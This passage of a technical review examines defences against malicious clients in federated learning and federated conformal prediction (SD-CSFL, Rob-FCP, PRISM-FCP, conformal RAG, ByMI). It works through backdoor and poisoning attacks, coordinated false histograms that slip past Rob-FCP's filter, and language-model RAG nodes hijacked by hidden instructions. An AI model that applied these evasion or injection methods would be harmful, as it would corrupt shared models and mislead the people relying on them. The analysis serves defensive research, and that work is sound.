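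Even these corrected figures are optimistic. At δ = 0.60, for example, they require at least three of the 12 attackers to have scores among the nine lowest. If an attack only raises entropy, as the authors expect for four of their five attacks, the best possible F1 would be 0.40 at δ = 0.25, 0.60 at δ = 0.60 and 0.65 at δ = 0.75. The largest δ would then perform best, so there would be no reason to prefer 0.60.

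There are several possible explanations for the mismatch:

- Tied scores could lower the number of flagged clients, since the rule keeps any client whose score equals a threshold. But three honest clients would have to be tied at a threshold to bring the false positives down from six to three. This is very unlikely when each score is an average over thousands of images. Ties also can't explain why too many clients are flagged at δ = 0.25.
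- Software packages calculate percentiles in slightly different ways. With 30 clients, this could reduce the number flagged at δ = 0.60 from 18 to 16 at most, which still gives a false-positive rate of 22%.
- The detection experiments may have used fewer clients. The paper's plots of individual scores show 15 clients instead of 30. But with 15 clients, of whom six are malicious, the usual calculation flags ten at δ = 0.60. At least four of the nine honest clients would be among them, for a false-positive rate of 44%.
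- The authors may have combined several rounds, for example by counting a client as flagged only if the server flagged it in more than half of them. Honest clients near a threshold would often escape this count. It could also include more than eight clients at δ = 0.25, because different clients can fill the eight places in different rounds. This fits all three rows, but the paper defines the false-positive budget per round and doesn't mention such a vote.
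- The code may calculate the thresholds in some other way, such as from the scores of an earlier round. The share of clients flagged would then no longer have to equal δ.

The last two explanations seem the most likely, and the released code should help settle the matter. Until then, an operator who implements the published rule should expect it to reject at least a third of honest clients in each round at δ = 0.60 with 40% attackers.

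### Percentiles compared with the median rule

Alharbi and colleagues also tested the median rule on CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers, using limits of 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations (SD). The last column gives the F1 score calculated from the published rates.

| Rule and skew | FPR | Detection | F1, published | F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ± 1.5 SD, a = 0.9 | 2% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
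| Median ± 0.5 SD, a = 0.9 | 6% | 93% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Percentiles, a = 0.9 | 17% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Median ± 1.5 SD, a = 0.5 | 9% | 45% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Median ± 0.5 SD, a = 0.5 | 18% | 67% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Percentiles, a = 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The SD-CSFL paper concludes that the percentile rule has the higher F1 at both levels of skew. But at a = 0.9, F1 calculated from the paper's own rates is higher for the narrower median rule, at 0.92 against 0.89. All four published F1 values for the median rule are lower than its rates imply, while those for the percentile rule match its rates.

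Averaging F1 over rounds could explain part of the gap, because the average of per-round F1 values can be lower than the F1 calculated from the average rates. In the worst case, the rule catches every attacker in 93% of rounds and none in the rest. The average F1 would then be about 0.88, which is still above the published 0.85 and nearly equal to the percentile rule's.

In each round, the median rule at a = 0.9 misses about one attacker and rejects about one honest client. The percentile rule misses no attackers and rejects three honest clients, or six if it works as described. An operator most worried about a single backdoor would prefer the percentile rule, while one who most needs to keep honest data might prefer the median rule.

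At a = 0.5, the percentile rule's advantage is much clearer. The narrower median rule misses a third of the attackers and rejects nearly as many honest clients. Skewed data probably widen the spread of honest scores, which raises the standard deviation and lets more attackers through. However, this comparison relies on the percentile results that the counting argument calls into question.

### Running time

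SD-CSFL took 19.45 seconds per round, in the middle of the range of methods that Alharbi and colleagues timed.

| Method | Seconds per round | Relative to SD-CSFL |
|---|---|---|
| FedDF | 141.71 | 7.3 times as long |
| RKD | 42.03 | 2.2 times as long |
| FLAME | 37.06 | 1.9 times as long |
| SD-CSFL | 19.45 | the same |
| RFCL | 2.75 | about a seventh |
| RLR | 0.02 | about a thousandth |

The measurement covers scoring, thresholding and filtering. It excludes the time to generate the synthetic images, which is reasonable because the server generates them once, before training starts.

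The times for the other five methods match those in the thesis chapter on RKD to a hundredth of a second. Alharbi probably reused the earlier measurements, so the comparison is fair only if the hardware and the task were the same. That chapter also lists FedBE, at 198.77 seconds. Neither the paper nor the thesis states which dataset the times refer to, and ResNet50 would take far longer per image than the small CIFAR-10 network.

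The computing time grows in proportion to the number of clients. If the times are for CIFAR-10, the server ran 30 models on 14,523 images each, or about 436,000 predictions per round. At the same speed, 1,000 clients would take nearly 11 minutes per round. Using 1,000 calibration images instead of 14,523 would cut the time for 30 clients to about 1.3 seconds.

### What the experiments leave out

The biggest gap in the experiments is the false-positive rate when nobody is attacking, which is the normal state of most federations. Alharbi and colleagues ran SD-CSFL without attackers on CIFAR-10 at a = 0.9. They report good accuracy for most methods, with Krum as the exception, and attack success close to zero for all of them, but not how many clients SD-CSFL rejected. If it followed the published rule at δ = 0.60, it rejected 18 of the 30 clients in every round.

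Good accuracy in that run would therefore show that 12 honest models are enough to train on this dataset, not that the detector avoided rejecting honest clients. Such rejections could do much more harm in a federation where only a few hospitals have images of a rare disease. If the server kept rejecting those hospitals, overall accuracy might hardly change, even though the model would be worse for their patients.

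None of the five attacks targets the entropy score, so the results cover only attackers who don't know how SD-CSFL works or don't use that knowledge.

Alharbi's thesis lists limitations concerning image quality, percentile tuning and the amount of computation needed. It doesn't list false positives when there is no attack, or attackers who train to evade the score. A later chapter does name collusion between attackers as an open problem for federations of institutions, where each member has a large influence on the model.

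There doesn't appear to be an independent replication yet. The thesis lists an earlier version of the paper, with a different title, as under review for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but no reviews seem to be public. Lancaster University's *Synthetic Data-Driven Conformity Scoring Framework for Robust Federated Learning* (2026), a short post published after the WACV presentation, repeats that the method improves protection against both kinds of attack and that the code is on GitHub, but gives no new results.

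A useful replication would record how many honest and malicious clients the server flags in each round, separately for each attack and for runs with no attack. Those counts would show whether the published rule can match the reported rates. Collecting them would take almost no extra work, since the server already computes every flag.

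## Comparing the score distributions that clients report

SD-CSFL evaluates clients by the models they send during training. Other research addresses the stage after training, when every client has the same model and the goal is to produce prediction sets that contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Each client runs the model on its own labelled data and reports scores for how well the predictions fit the labels, and the server combines these scores into a common threshold. The server can't see the data, so a malicious client can report false scores and make everyone's prediction sets too small or too large.

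The main defence, Rob-FCP, compares the score distributions that clients report and excludes the clients whose distributions differ most from the others. Its guarantee covers how often the prediction sets contain the correct label, not whether the model has been poisoned.

### Setting a threshold together

A hospital can build prediction sets from its own labelled images. It scores how badly the correct label fits the model's prediction for each image, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that label. It sets a threshold near the 90th percentile of these scores. The prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores at or below the threshold.

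With few images, the threshold is unreliable, which is a reason to combine several hospitals' data. Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer (2021) averaged the thresholds of four simulated hospitals in *Distribution-Free Federated Learning with Conformal Predictions*. On images of blood cells, the average prediction set shrank from 5.4 labels with one hospital's threshold to 2.3 with the averaged threshold. On images of colorectal tissue, it shrank from 5.0 to 2.0. Averaging didn't help on the two smallest datasets. Three of the four hospitals had 30% of their calibration labels shuffled, so the method tolerated some careless errors.

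The standard version of federated conformal prediction pools the scores themselves. If K clients hold N scores between them, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(N + K), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, give the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + K/(N + K)

where coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label. With ten clients, 10,000 scores and a 90% target, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%. In practice, clients send compressed summaries of their scores, which widens both limits slightly.

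The guarantee holds even when clients have different kinds of data, provided each client's new examples are exchangeable with its own calibration examples. But the 90% is an average over clients, weighted roughly by how many scores each holds, so a client with unusual data may get less. *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023) constructs separate prediction sets for each client, and *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) deals with clients whose class proportions differ. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) warns that some federated methods assume clients have similar data and fall far below their target when clients' inputs differ.

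### How much damage false scores can do

Suppose 40% of clients are malicious and claim that the model fits all their data perfectly. The server sets the threshold to exclude the worst-fitting 10% of the pooled scores. All of these come from the honest 60%, so the threshold excludes 10/60, or 16.7%, of honest scores and coverage falls to 83.3%. The 16.7% is the limit α/(1 − ε) that applies to any contaminated conformal test, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.4. Kang and colleagues measured coverage between 80.5% and 83.7% on five datasets under this attack, close to the calculated 83.3%.

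The same clients do more damage if they instead claim that the model fits their data as badly as possible. The worst-fitting 10% of the pool then consists entirely of false scores, and the threshold becomes so lenient that every prediction set contains every label. This gives 100% coverage but makes the sets useless. If all clients hold the same amount of data and the coverage target is 90%, this attack requires only slightly more than 10% of clients to be malicious, whereas lowering coverage to 50% by claiming the best possible fit would require 80%.

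### How Rob-FCP finds outliers

Kang and colleagues have each client summarise its scores as a histogram, which gives the share of scores in each of H bins. The server then takes these steps:

1. It computes the distance between every pair of histograms.
2. For each client, it averages the distances to the K_b − 1 nearest other clients, where K_b is the number of honest clients.
3. It keeps the K_b clients with the lowest averages and computes the threshold from their scores alone.

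The method uses K_b − 1 neighbours because an honest client should have that many other honest clients nearby. The next table applies the method to five clients, four of them honest, with three-bin histograms. The distance between two histograms is the sum of the absolute differences between their bins.

| Client and histogram | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E | Average of three nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
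| A (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| B (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| C (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| D (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| E (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | – | 1.47 |

The server removes client E because its average score is by far the highest. Suppose the bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into thirds, higher scores mean a worse fit, scores are spread evenly within each bin, and all clients hold the same number of scores. Removing E then lowers the 90% threshold from 0.89 to 0.78. With E included, the prediction sets would cover 95% of the honest clients' data, so they would be larger than necessary.

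Rob-FCP's filter always removes K − K_b clients and does not limit the probability of rejecting an honest one. It is therefore not a conformal test of the clients, even though Rob-FCP is a method for conformal prediction.

### Attackers who report the same histogram

Rob-FCP requires honest clients to outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, attackers who all send the same histogram have enough neighbours at distance zero to look normal. Sending identical histograms also helps attackers when they are a minority. With 12 attackers among 30 clients, K_b is 18, and each attacker's 17 nearest neighbours include the 11 other attackers, all at distance zero. Its average distance to all 17 is therefore about a third of its average distance to the six honest clients among them.

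Kang and colleagues argue that the server removes attackers whose histograms are far from the honest ones, and that attackers whose histograms are close can change the threshold only slightly. The second claim is too optimistic when many attackers coordinate.

Suppose the honest histograms lie 0.2 apart. Each attacker takes a typical honest histogram and moves the worst-fitting sixth of its scores to the best-fitting end, which puts it about 0.4 from the honest clients. Its average distance is then 6/17 × 0.4, or 0.14, compared with 0.2 for an honest client. The server keeps all 12 attackers and removes 12 of the 18 honest clients. At a 90% target, coverage falls to about 79%, which is worse than the 83% under the crude version of the attack with no filter. Kang and colleagues report that Rob-FCP withstood attackers who mimic honest clients, but mimicking an honest client is a different attack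 from choosing the most harmful histogram that can pass the filter.

### Estimating the number of honest clients

The server usually doesn't know K_b. If it sets K_b too high, it keeps attackers, and if it sets K_b too low, it drops honest clients. In the five-client example, where the four honest clients tie at 0.20, setting K_b = 3 forces the server to drop one of them as well as E.

Rob-FCP can estimate K_b from the histograms. The server starts with a guess, such as half of all clients, and ranks the clients from least to most suspicious. For each possible number z of honest clients, it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the first z histograms. It then subtracts the average log-likelihood of the remaining clients from that of the first z. It chooses the z with the largest difference, because the fitted distribution then describes the supposedly honest clients well and the others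 badly. The server can repeat the process with this z as its next guess.

Kang and colleagues prove that the estimate is probably right if the attackers' histograms are far from the honest average and the first guess is greater than the number of attackers but no greater than the number of honest clients. The proof also assumes that all honest histograms come from one normal distribution with a positive definite covariance matrix. The covariance matrix of real histograms is not positive definite because their bins always add up to one, so a practical version has to drop a bin or adjust the matrix slightly. The formula divides by zero when z equals the total number of clients, so it needs a special rule for the case with no attackers.

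In the experiments, the estimates were close to the true number of attackers and coverage stayed near its target.

### The coverage bound

Kang and colleagues also prove a bound on coverage. Let K_m be the number of malicious clients and τ = K_m/K_b. The malicious clients hold N_m scores in total, and the honest client with the fewest has n_b. With high probability,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − P − (N_m/n_b) · σ/(1 − τ) − a small error from compressing the scores

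where

P = (H·z / (2√n_b)) · (1 + (N_m/n_b) · 2/(1 − τ))

Here z is a multiplier from the normal distribution, usually between 3 and 4, and σ is the largest distance between any two honest clients' expected histograms, the ones they would have with unlimited data. An upper bound adds similar penalties to 1 − α.

The theorem assumes that most clients are honest, that their scores fall into the bins like independent draws, and that the server knows how many scores each client really has. Without the last assumption, a malicious client could gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

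The penalty for differences between clients grows quickly with the number of attackers. These values follow from the formula for 30 clients with equally many scores:

| Malicious clients | Penalty | Largest σ that keeps the penalty within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4σ | 0.015 |
| 6 | 8σ | 0.006 |
| 12 | 36σ | 0.0014 |
| 14 | 112σ | 0.0004 |

With 12 attackers, the bound is useful only if the honest clients' expected histograms are almost identical. Kang and colleagues write that coverage approaches its target as honest clients collect more data. This is true only if the attackers' data don't grow at the same rate, because otherwise N_m/n_b and this penalty stay the same.

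The other penalty, P, comes from sampling error and does shrink with more data, but slowly. With ten clients, four of them malicious, 1,000 scores per client and ten-bin histograms, P is about 13 at 95% confidence, or 1,300 percentage points, which makes the bound uninformative. Reducing P to 5 percentage points would take roughly 70 million scores per client. Kang and colleagues describe their bounds as tight on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of images in 200 classes. But the formula can give a tight bound only with very few bins, very few malicious scores or a great deal of data, so for most federations the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

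### How well Rob-FCP worked

Kang and colleagues tested Rob-FCP with 40% malicious clients, a 90% coverage target and data split unevenly across clients (a = 0.5). The table gives coverage and the average number of labels per prediction set on CIFAR-10.

| False scores | Without filtering | With Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 82.9%, 1.76 labels | 89.7%, 2.32 labels |
| Worst possible fit | 100%, 10 labels | 89.2%, 2.35 labels |
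| Random noise added | 97.0%, 3.86 labels | 92.1%, 2.62 labels |

The other four datasets, which include sleep recordings and tissue images, gave similar results. Under the first two attacks, Rob-FCP's coverage stayed between 89.2% and 90.4%. With random noise, it was about 2 to 3 percentage points above the target on four of the five datasets, perhaps because some noisy clients passed the filter.

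More uneven data made little difference. With a between 0.1 and 0.9, coverage under the perfect-fit attack ranged from 88.7% to 91.3% with filtering and from 78.0% to 85.0% without it. This is encouraging, but attackers in this attack put every score in a single bin, so they are easy to find even if the honest histograms vary a lot.

### Sharing only part of the model

Rob-FCP assumes that training was secure. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) proposes PRISM-FCP, which is meant to protect both training and calibration. During training, each client sends only M of the model's D parameters per round, chosen at random. For the remaining parameters, the server uses the values in its current global model. After training, the server filters the clients' histograms.

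Partial sharing weakens random noise because most of the noise never reaches the server. If an attacker adds independent noise with variance v to each of the model's D parameters, the expected squared length of the noise sent is Dv when the attacker sends the whole model and Mv when it sends only M parameters. With D = 50, M = 15 and v = 0.1, sending only M parameters reduces this from 5 to 1.5. Honest clients also send less, which slows training, so the method helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the slowdown.

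The factor M/D applies to noise of a given strength, but an attacker can multiply the noise by √(D/M), or 1.83 in this example, to restore its original squared length without knowing which parameters the server will request. The theory also covers only linear regression. A steady push in one direction differs from noise because partial sharing slows the attacker and the honest clients by the same proportion. Lari and colleagues don't claim protection against attackers who adapt to the method.

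In their main simulation, 20 of 100 clients were malicious in both stages. The prediction intervals, which replace prediction sets when the model predicts a number, were 1.76 wide, about 14% narrower than Rob-FCP's 2.04. Both methods' intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The improvement was similar on a dataset of superconducting materials, where the width fell from 74.3 to 64.1 kelvin when clients shared a quarter of the parameters. However, that experiment gave 100 clients 3,000 records each from a dataset of 21,263, so different clients often held the same records.

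Lari and colleagues also compared partial sharing with other ways of combining updates. Every method in the next table used the same kind of histogram filter after training. The attacks on training are random noise, "A Little Is Enough" and sign flipping, in which attackers reverse their updates and enlarge them slightly. The widths for the first two attacks come from runs in which the attackers also claimed a perfect fit after training. Coverage was close to 90% for every width in the table. The data differ between columns, so widths are comparable only within a column.

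| Training method | Parameters shared | Width, noise | Width, "A Little Is Enough" | Width, sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging (Rob-FCP) | 100% | 2.04 | 0.43 | diverged |
| Partial sharing (PRISM-FCP) | 20% | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Median of each parameter | 100% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Partial sharing doesn't give the narrowest intervals against any of the three attacks. Its theory was developed for random noise, but under that attack the median produced intervals about a quarter as wide. When attackers combined "A Little Is Enough" with random noise in their reported scores, partial sharing kept coverage closest to the target, at 89.9%, while the other three methods covered more than intended, between 92.9% and 96.0%. The clearest advantage of partial sharing is that it sends 80% less data. Combining it with the median kept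 that saving and gave an interval width of 0.50 under random noise.

Partial sharing had little effect on a neural network with 210,945 parameters that predicts a song's release year. Under random noise, the average interval was 27.6 years wide when clients shared 30% of the parameters and 28.9 years when they shared all of them. The standard deviation of the widths between runs was about four years.

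*Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026), a related conference paper by the same researchers, reports much larger gains over Rob-FCP, with intervals 1.8 times tighter. The two papers' simulations are very similar, with the same numbers of clients, attackers and parameters, although the attackers add noise slightly more often in the conference paper. The longer paper's figure of 14% is safer to use because that paper gives full tables and tests more settings.

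### Nearest or farthest neighbours

The two partial-sharing papers also score the histograms differently. The conference paper uses the nearest neighbours, as Rob-FCP does, while the longer paper by Lari and colleagues adds up the distances to the K_b − 1 farthest clients. The second rule works better against the 12 coordinated attackers described above. Each attacker's 17 farthest clients are all honest, so its score is 17 × 0.4 = 6.8. An honest client's 17 farthest are the 12 attackers and five honest clients, so its score is 12 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.8. The attackers score higher, so the server removes all 12, whereas it keeps them under the nearest-neighbour rule.

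Lari and colleagues prove that this filter makes no mistakes if the attackers' histograms are far enough from the honest ones. Suppose all attackers send the same histogram, and every honest histogram lies within a distance r of a common reference. The guarantee then requires the attackers' histogram to be at least 3.7r from the reference when 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and 7.2r when 40 are. The proof assumes that honest clients would all have the same error distribution under an ideal model, which is unrealistic for non-IID data.

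Coverage can be good even when detection is imperfect. With 25-bin histograms and attackers who added random noise to their scores, the filter caught only 72–74% of attackers on the superconductor data. It missed about five attackers on average and wrongly removed as many honest clients, yet coverage was 90.7%. With 100 bins, it caught 97–98% of attackers and coverage was 90.1%. Such errors are tolerable if the server only needs a sound threshold, but not if it will also ban the clients it flags.

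### When clients also score new questions

In the methods above, clients influence the threshold but not the scores of new examples elsewhere. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) studies a system in which clients influence both. The clients are several organisations, called nodes, that keep private collections of documents. A central hub sends each question to all of them, every node uses its documents to score the possible answers, and the hub averages the scores. Malicious nodes can lie both when the hub sets the threshold and when it answers a question. Rob-FCP and PRISM-FCP protect only the threshold-setting stage.

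The operator declares a maximum number A of malicious nodes, but the method doesn't try to identify them. Any group of at least K − A of the K nodes could therefore be the honest one. All nodes score the same calibration questions, and the hub computes a separate threshold for each possible group. It keeps an answer if, for at least one group, the answer's average score is within that group's threshold. If at most A nodes are malicious, the true honest group is among those considered, so coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the malicious nodes report.

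Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which material conducts electricity. Their example has 16 nodes, at most two of which are malicious, and lower scores mean better answers. Fourteen nodes score 0 on every calibration question and give copper 0, wood 0.1, glass 0.2 and rubber 0.3. The other two score 0.8 on every calibration question and give every material 0.9.

Every node's score for wood is exactly 0.1 above its calibration score, so every group's average for wood exceeds that group's threshold, and the hub rejects wood. A looser rule might compare one group's average with another group's threshold. A group containing both unusual nodes and 12 others has a threshold of 1.6/14, or 0.114. The other 14 nodes give wood an average of 0.1, so the looser rule would keep it.

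In simulations where malicious nodes always sent the highest possible score, raising A from two to six added about a fifth of an answer per question, compared with about one answer for a simpler method with the same coverage guarantee. Dubey and colleagues also used 16 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, as nodes and hijacked some of them with instructions hidden in the text. The method still reached its 90% target, with 45–75% fewer surplus answers than the simpler method. When the hub dropped the two nodes that made the most mistakes on test questions, the sets were smaller, but two thirds of the runs lost answers that the honest nodes supported.

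This guarantee is much stronger than Rob-FCP's because it doesn't depend on honest nodes having similar scores or on malicious nodes having different ones. However, the hub must check 137 groups for 16 nodes with A = 2, and 43,745 for 64 nodes with A = 3. All nodes see the calibration questions, which may be sensitive, and the hub sees each node's scores. The nodes' documents and models must also stay fixed after calibration, so the method doesn't carry over directly to training, where the model changes every round.

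### Honest scores from a poisoned model

A client can send poisoned weights during training and then report its scores honestly. In standard federated conformal prediction, all clients compute their scores with the same final model. The attacker's histogram therefore looks like that of any other client with similar data, which gives Rob-FCP no basis for removing it. Even if the server removed the histogram, the model would still be poisoned.

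Conformal prediction can reach its target coverage with any model, including a useless one. If a ten-class model guesses at random and the classes are equally common, its prediction sets need about nine labels each to reach 90% coverage. An operator would notice such large sets, so attacks that ruin accuracy are fairly easy to spot at this stage.

Backdoors are much harder to notice because, as with entropy scores, the calibration images don't contain the trigger, so coverage and set size both look normal. Images with the trigger are not exchangeable with the calibration images, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them. If 1% of new images contain the trigger and their prediction sets never include the correct label, overall coverage is still 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the 90% target.

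## Acting on flags over many clients and rounds

A conformal test limits the chance of a false flag for one client in one round. A server tests every client in every round, so false flags accumulate even at a low rate. At the 5% level, 18 honest clients produce an average of 0.9 false flags per round, or 90 over 100 rounds. If rounds were independent, the server would flag any given honest client at least once in 100 rounds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a ban after a single flag would eventually remove nearly every client.

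### Why false alarms cluster

Rounds aren't independent, because a client trains on the same data each time and its score probably keeps about the same rank among the clients. In the extreme case, the ranking never changes. The server then has a 5% chance of flagging a given honest client in every round and a 95% chance of never flagging it. The average total is still 90 false flags, but they all fall on the same one or two clients, if any. This is worse than spreading them evenly, because missing five rounds out of 100 has little effect on a client's contribution, while missing all 100 excludes its data completely.

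False alarms also cluster within a round because the server compares all clients with the same reference scores. If those scores happen to be low, every honest client looks more suspicious. With 19 reference scores and 18 honest clients, the server raises at least one false alarm in a round exactly when one of those clients has the highest of the 37 scores. The probability of this is 18/37, or 49%, compared with 60% if the tests were independent. The average is 0.9 false alarms per round either way, so they occur in fewer rounds but in larger groups. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two honest clients' p-values is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference scores. For n = 19, this is about 0.05.

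### Limiting the share of false flags

An operator who has to investigate each flag may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the number of honest clients flagged. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged clients who are honest, counting the share as zero when the server flags no one. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that reviews suspicious transactions by hand, where each false flag takes up staff time.

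The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 30 clients and a 10% target, it works as follows:

1. Sort the 30 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.10 × 1/30, the second smallest with 0.10 × 2/30, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit, and flag that client and every client before it.

If the server flags R clients with a cut-off of t, at most about 30t honest clients fall below it by chance, so at most about 30t/R of the flags are false. The procedure picks the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate within 10%. The cut-off becomes more lenient as more attackers stand out.

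The original proof requires independent p-values, but clients that share a reference set have dependent ones. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works because the dependence is positive. Higher reference scores, for example, make every client look more normal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents this as a textbook result. If a share π₀ of the clients is honest, the false discovery rate is at most π₀ times the target. With 18 honest clients among 30, a 10% target gives a limit of 6%.

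If there are no attackers, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of flagging anyone. At a 10% target, the server flags none of the 30 clients in at least 90% of such rounds on average. A separate 5% test of each client would flag 1.5 of them per round, and SD-CSFL's published rule would flag 18.

The price is a need for more reference clients. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), and a lone attacker has to get below 0.10/30, or 1/300. The server can therefore flag it on its own only with at least 299 references. Several attackers who all score above every reference are easier to catch, because they share the smallest p-value and the limit rises with their number:

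| Attackers with the smallest p-value | References needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 6 | 49 |
| 12 | 24 |

With 24 references and 12 such attackers, each attacker has a p-value of 1/25, which equals the limit of 0.10 × 12/30. The server flags all 12 and any honest client that also scores above every reference. It flags 0.72 honest clients per round on average, and the false discovery rate is about 5%, within the 6% limit.

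Like the limit for a single test, this guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. It also applies to each round separately. If attackers are active in only ten of 100 rounds, the server can falsely flag clients in about nine of the other 90, so more than 10% of all its flags could be wrong.

### ByMI

In *ByMI*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024) control the false discovery rate without a trusted reference set or p-values. They call an unreliable participant a Byzantine machine, a term from distributed computing for one that may send anything.

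Each machine splits its data into two halves and sends a gradient from each. The server estimates the honest machines' average gradient from the first halves, using a method that resists outliers. It subtracts this average from both of a machine's gradients, rescales the components so that none dominates, and takes the dot product of the two differences as the machine's score. An honest machine's two differences are independent noise, so its score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Poisoned data shifts both of a machine's gradients in the same direction, which makes its score large and positive.

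Honest scores are symmetric around zero, so the number of scores below −L estimates how many honest ones lie above L. The server chooses the smallest L for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −L) / (number of scores at or above L) ≤ 0.10

and flags the machines at or above L.

Qian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 124 machines, 12 of them malicious. The table gives results from the first round of training for inner product manipulation and for an attack that shifts the malicious machines' data.

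| Method | False discoveries, inner product | Detection, inner product | False discoveries, shifted data | Detection, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI | 5.4% | 100% | 5.5% | 81.7% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with approximate p-values | 79.6% | 7.6% | 54.1% | 84.6% |
| Krum | 78.9% | 26.4% | 52.5% | 59.4% |

The second row uses p-values based on a large-sample approximation instead of ranks, and most of its flags are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure depends on accurate p-values. The comparison is slightly unfair to Krum, which had to flag 14 machines and so was bound to make at least two mistakes.

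ByMI's results are impressive, but they come from a model with only 200 parameters, trained on features from an existing network, and from honest machines whose data all follow one distribution. This last assumption matters most because an honest client with only images of cats and trucks also departs from the average in the same direction in both halves, so ByMI would tend to flag it. Lari and colleagues warn that such methods can perform worse when clients differ strongly or when only some take part in each round.

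The formula also rules out small numbers of flags. Its numerator is at least 1, so at a 10% target the server must flag at least ten clients or none. With six attackers among 30 clients, flagging all six would mean flagging at least four honest clients too. Attackers could raise this minimum by forging their gradients. If two attackers each send two gradients that depart from the average in opposite directions, both attackers get very negative scores. The numerator is then at least 3, so the server must flag at least 30 clients or none.

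### Combining evidence over rounds

A client that looks slightly unusual in every round may deserve more suspicion than one that looks very unusual once. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up −2 log p and compares the total with a known distribution. It requires independent p-values, but a client's p-values are dependent across rounds, which causes false alarms. Suppose a client's p-value is 0.2 in each of ten rounds. The total is 32.2, above the 5% cut-off of 31.4, so Fisher's method flags the client. But if scores hardly change between rounds, ten rounds provide little more evidence than one, and about one honest client in five will have p-values this low in every round.

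Bates and colleagues found a similar failure when they combined p-values from different test points to check whether a batch contained any outliers. With three test points per reference score and large samples, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of reference sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. They derive a correction for this case, but it doesn't cover repeated tests of one client. Conformal tests also exist for streaming data, but according to Bates and colleagues, their guarantee covers only whether the stream contains any outliers. A server needs to know which client to exclude.

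The server can also ban clients by counting their flags, a cruder rule whose guarantee holds under any dependence between rounds. Suppose the server decides in advance to run 100 rounds at the 5% level and ban clients with 50 or more flags. An honest client gets at most five flags on average. If it had more than a 10% chance of getting 50 or more, its average would exceed five, so the probability of a wrongful ban is at most 10%. That probability is practically zero if the rounds are independent. In general, a server that tests at level α and bans clients flagged in at least a share s of the rounds will ban any given honest client with probability at most α/s. The rule can't catch an attacker who misbehaves in only a few rounds, so the server would still need to exclude flagged updates in each round.

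*SMTFL* (2025) also counts penalties over time. Its server sums clients' updates in small groups and gives every member a score of −1 when the group's combined update fails its test. It removes a client only when the client's total falls below a preset threshold, which allows for occasional errors. It also reshuffles the groups so that honest clients aren't repeatedly penalized for other members' updates. The threshold has to suit the length of training. If a client were falsely penalized in 5% of rounds and nothing offset those penalties, its total would average −5 after 100 rounds.

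Another option is to test only once. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends ByMI to networks without a central server, where each machine exchanges models with its neighbours. The machines first train for a while with an existing robust method. Each then tests its neighbours, cuts off those it flags and trains with the rest. Testing once prevents false alarms from accumulating, but any mistake lasts for the rest of training, and a malicious machine goes undetected if it behaves well until after the test. The method also assumes that honest machines have similarly distributed data.

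### What to do with a flagged client

The mildest response is to leave a flagged update out of the average for one round, but leaving out honest updates makes the average noisier. If clients' updates contain independent noise of equal size, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to their number. When all 30 clients are honest and SD-CSFL keeps 12, the variance is 30/12 = 2.5 times as large as with all 30. The server can partly compensate by training for more rounds, provided it rejects different clients each time. If it keeps rejecting the same ones, the global model learns nothing from their data, however long it trains.

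Instead of dropping a flagged client, the server could reduce its weight. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to contributions that appear valuable and gradually removes the others. Suppose a server halves the weight of 18 flagged clients out of 30. The variance is then only 12% higher than with all 30 at full weight. But an attacker among the 18 keeps most of its influence, because its share of the average falls only from 3.3% to 2.4%. Reducing weights is therefore better suited to uncertain flags than to clear ones.

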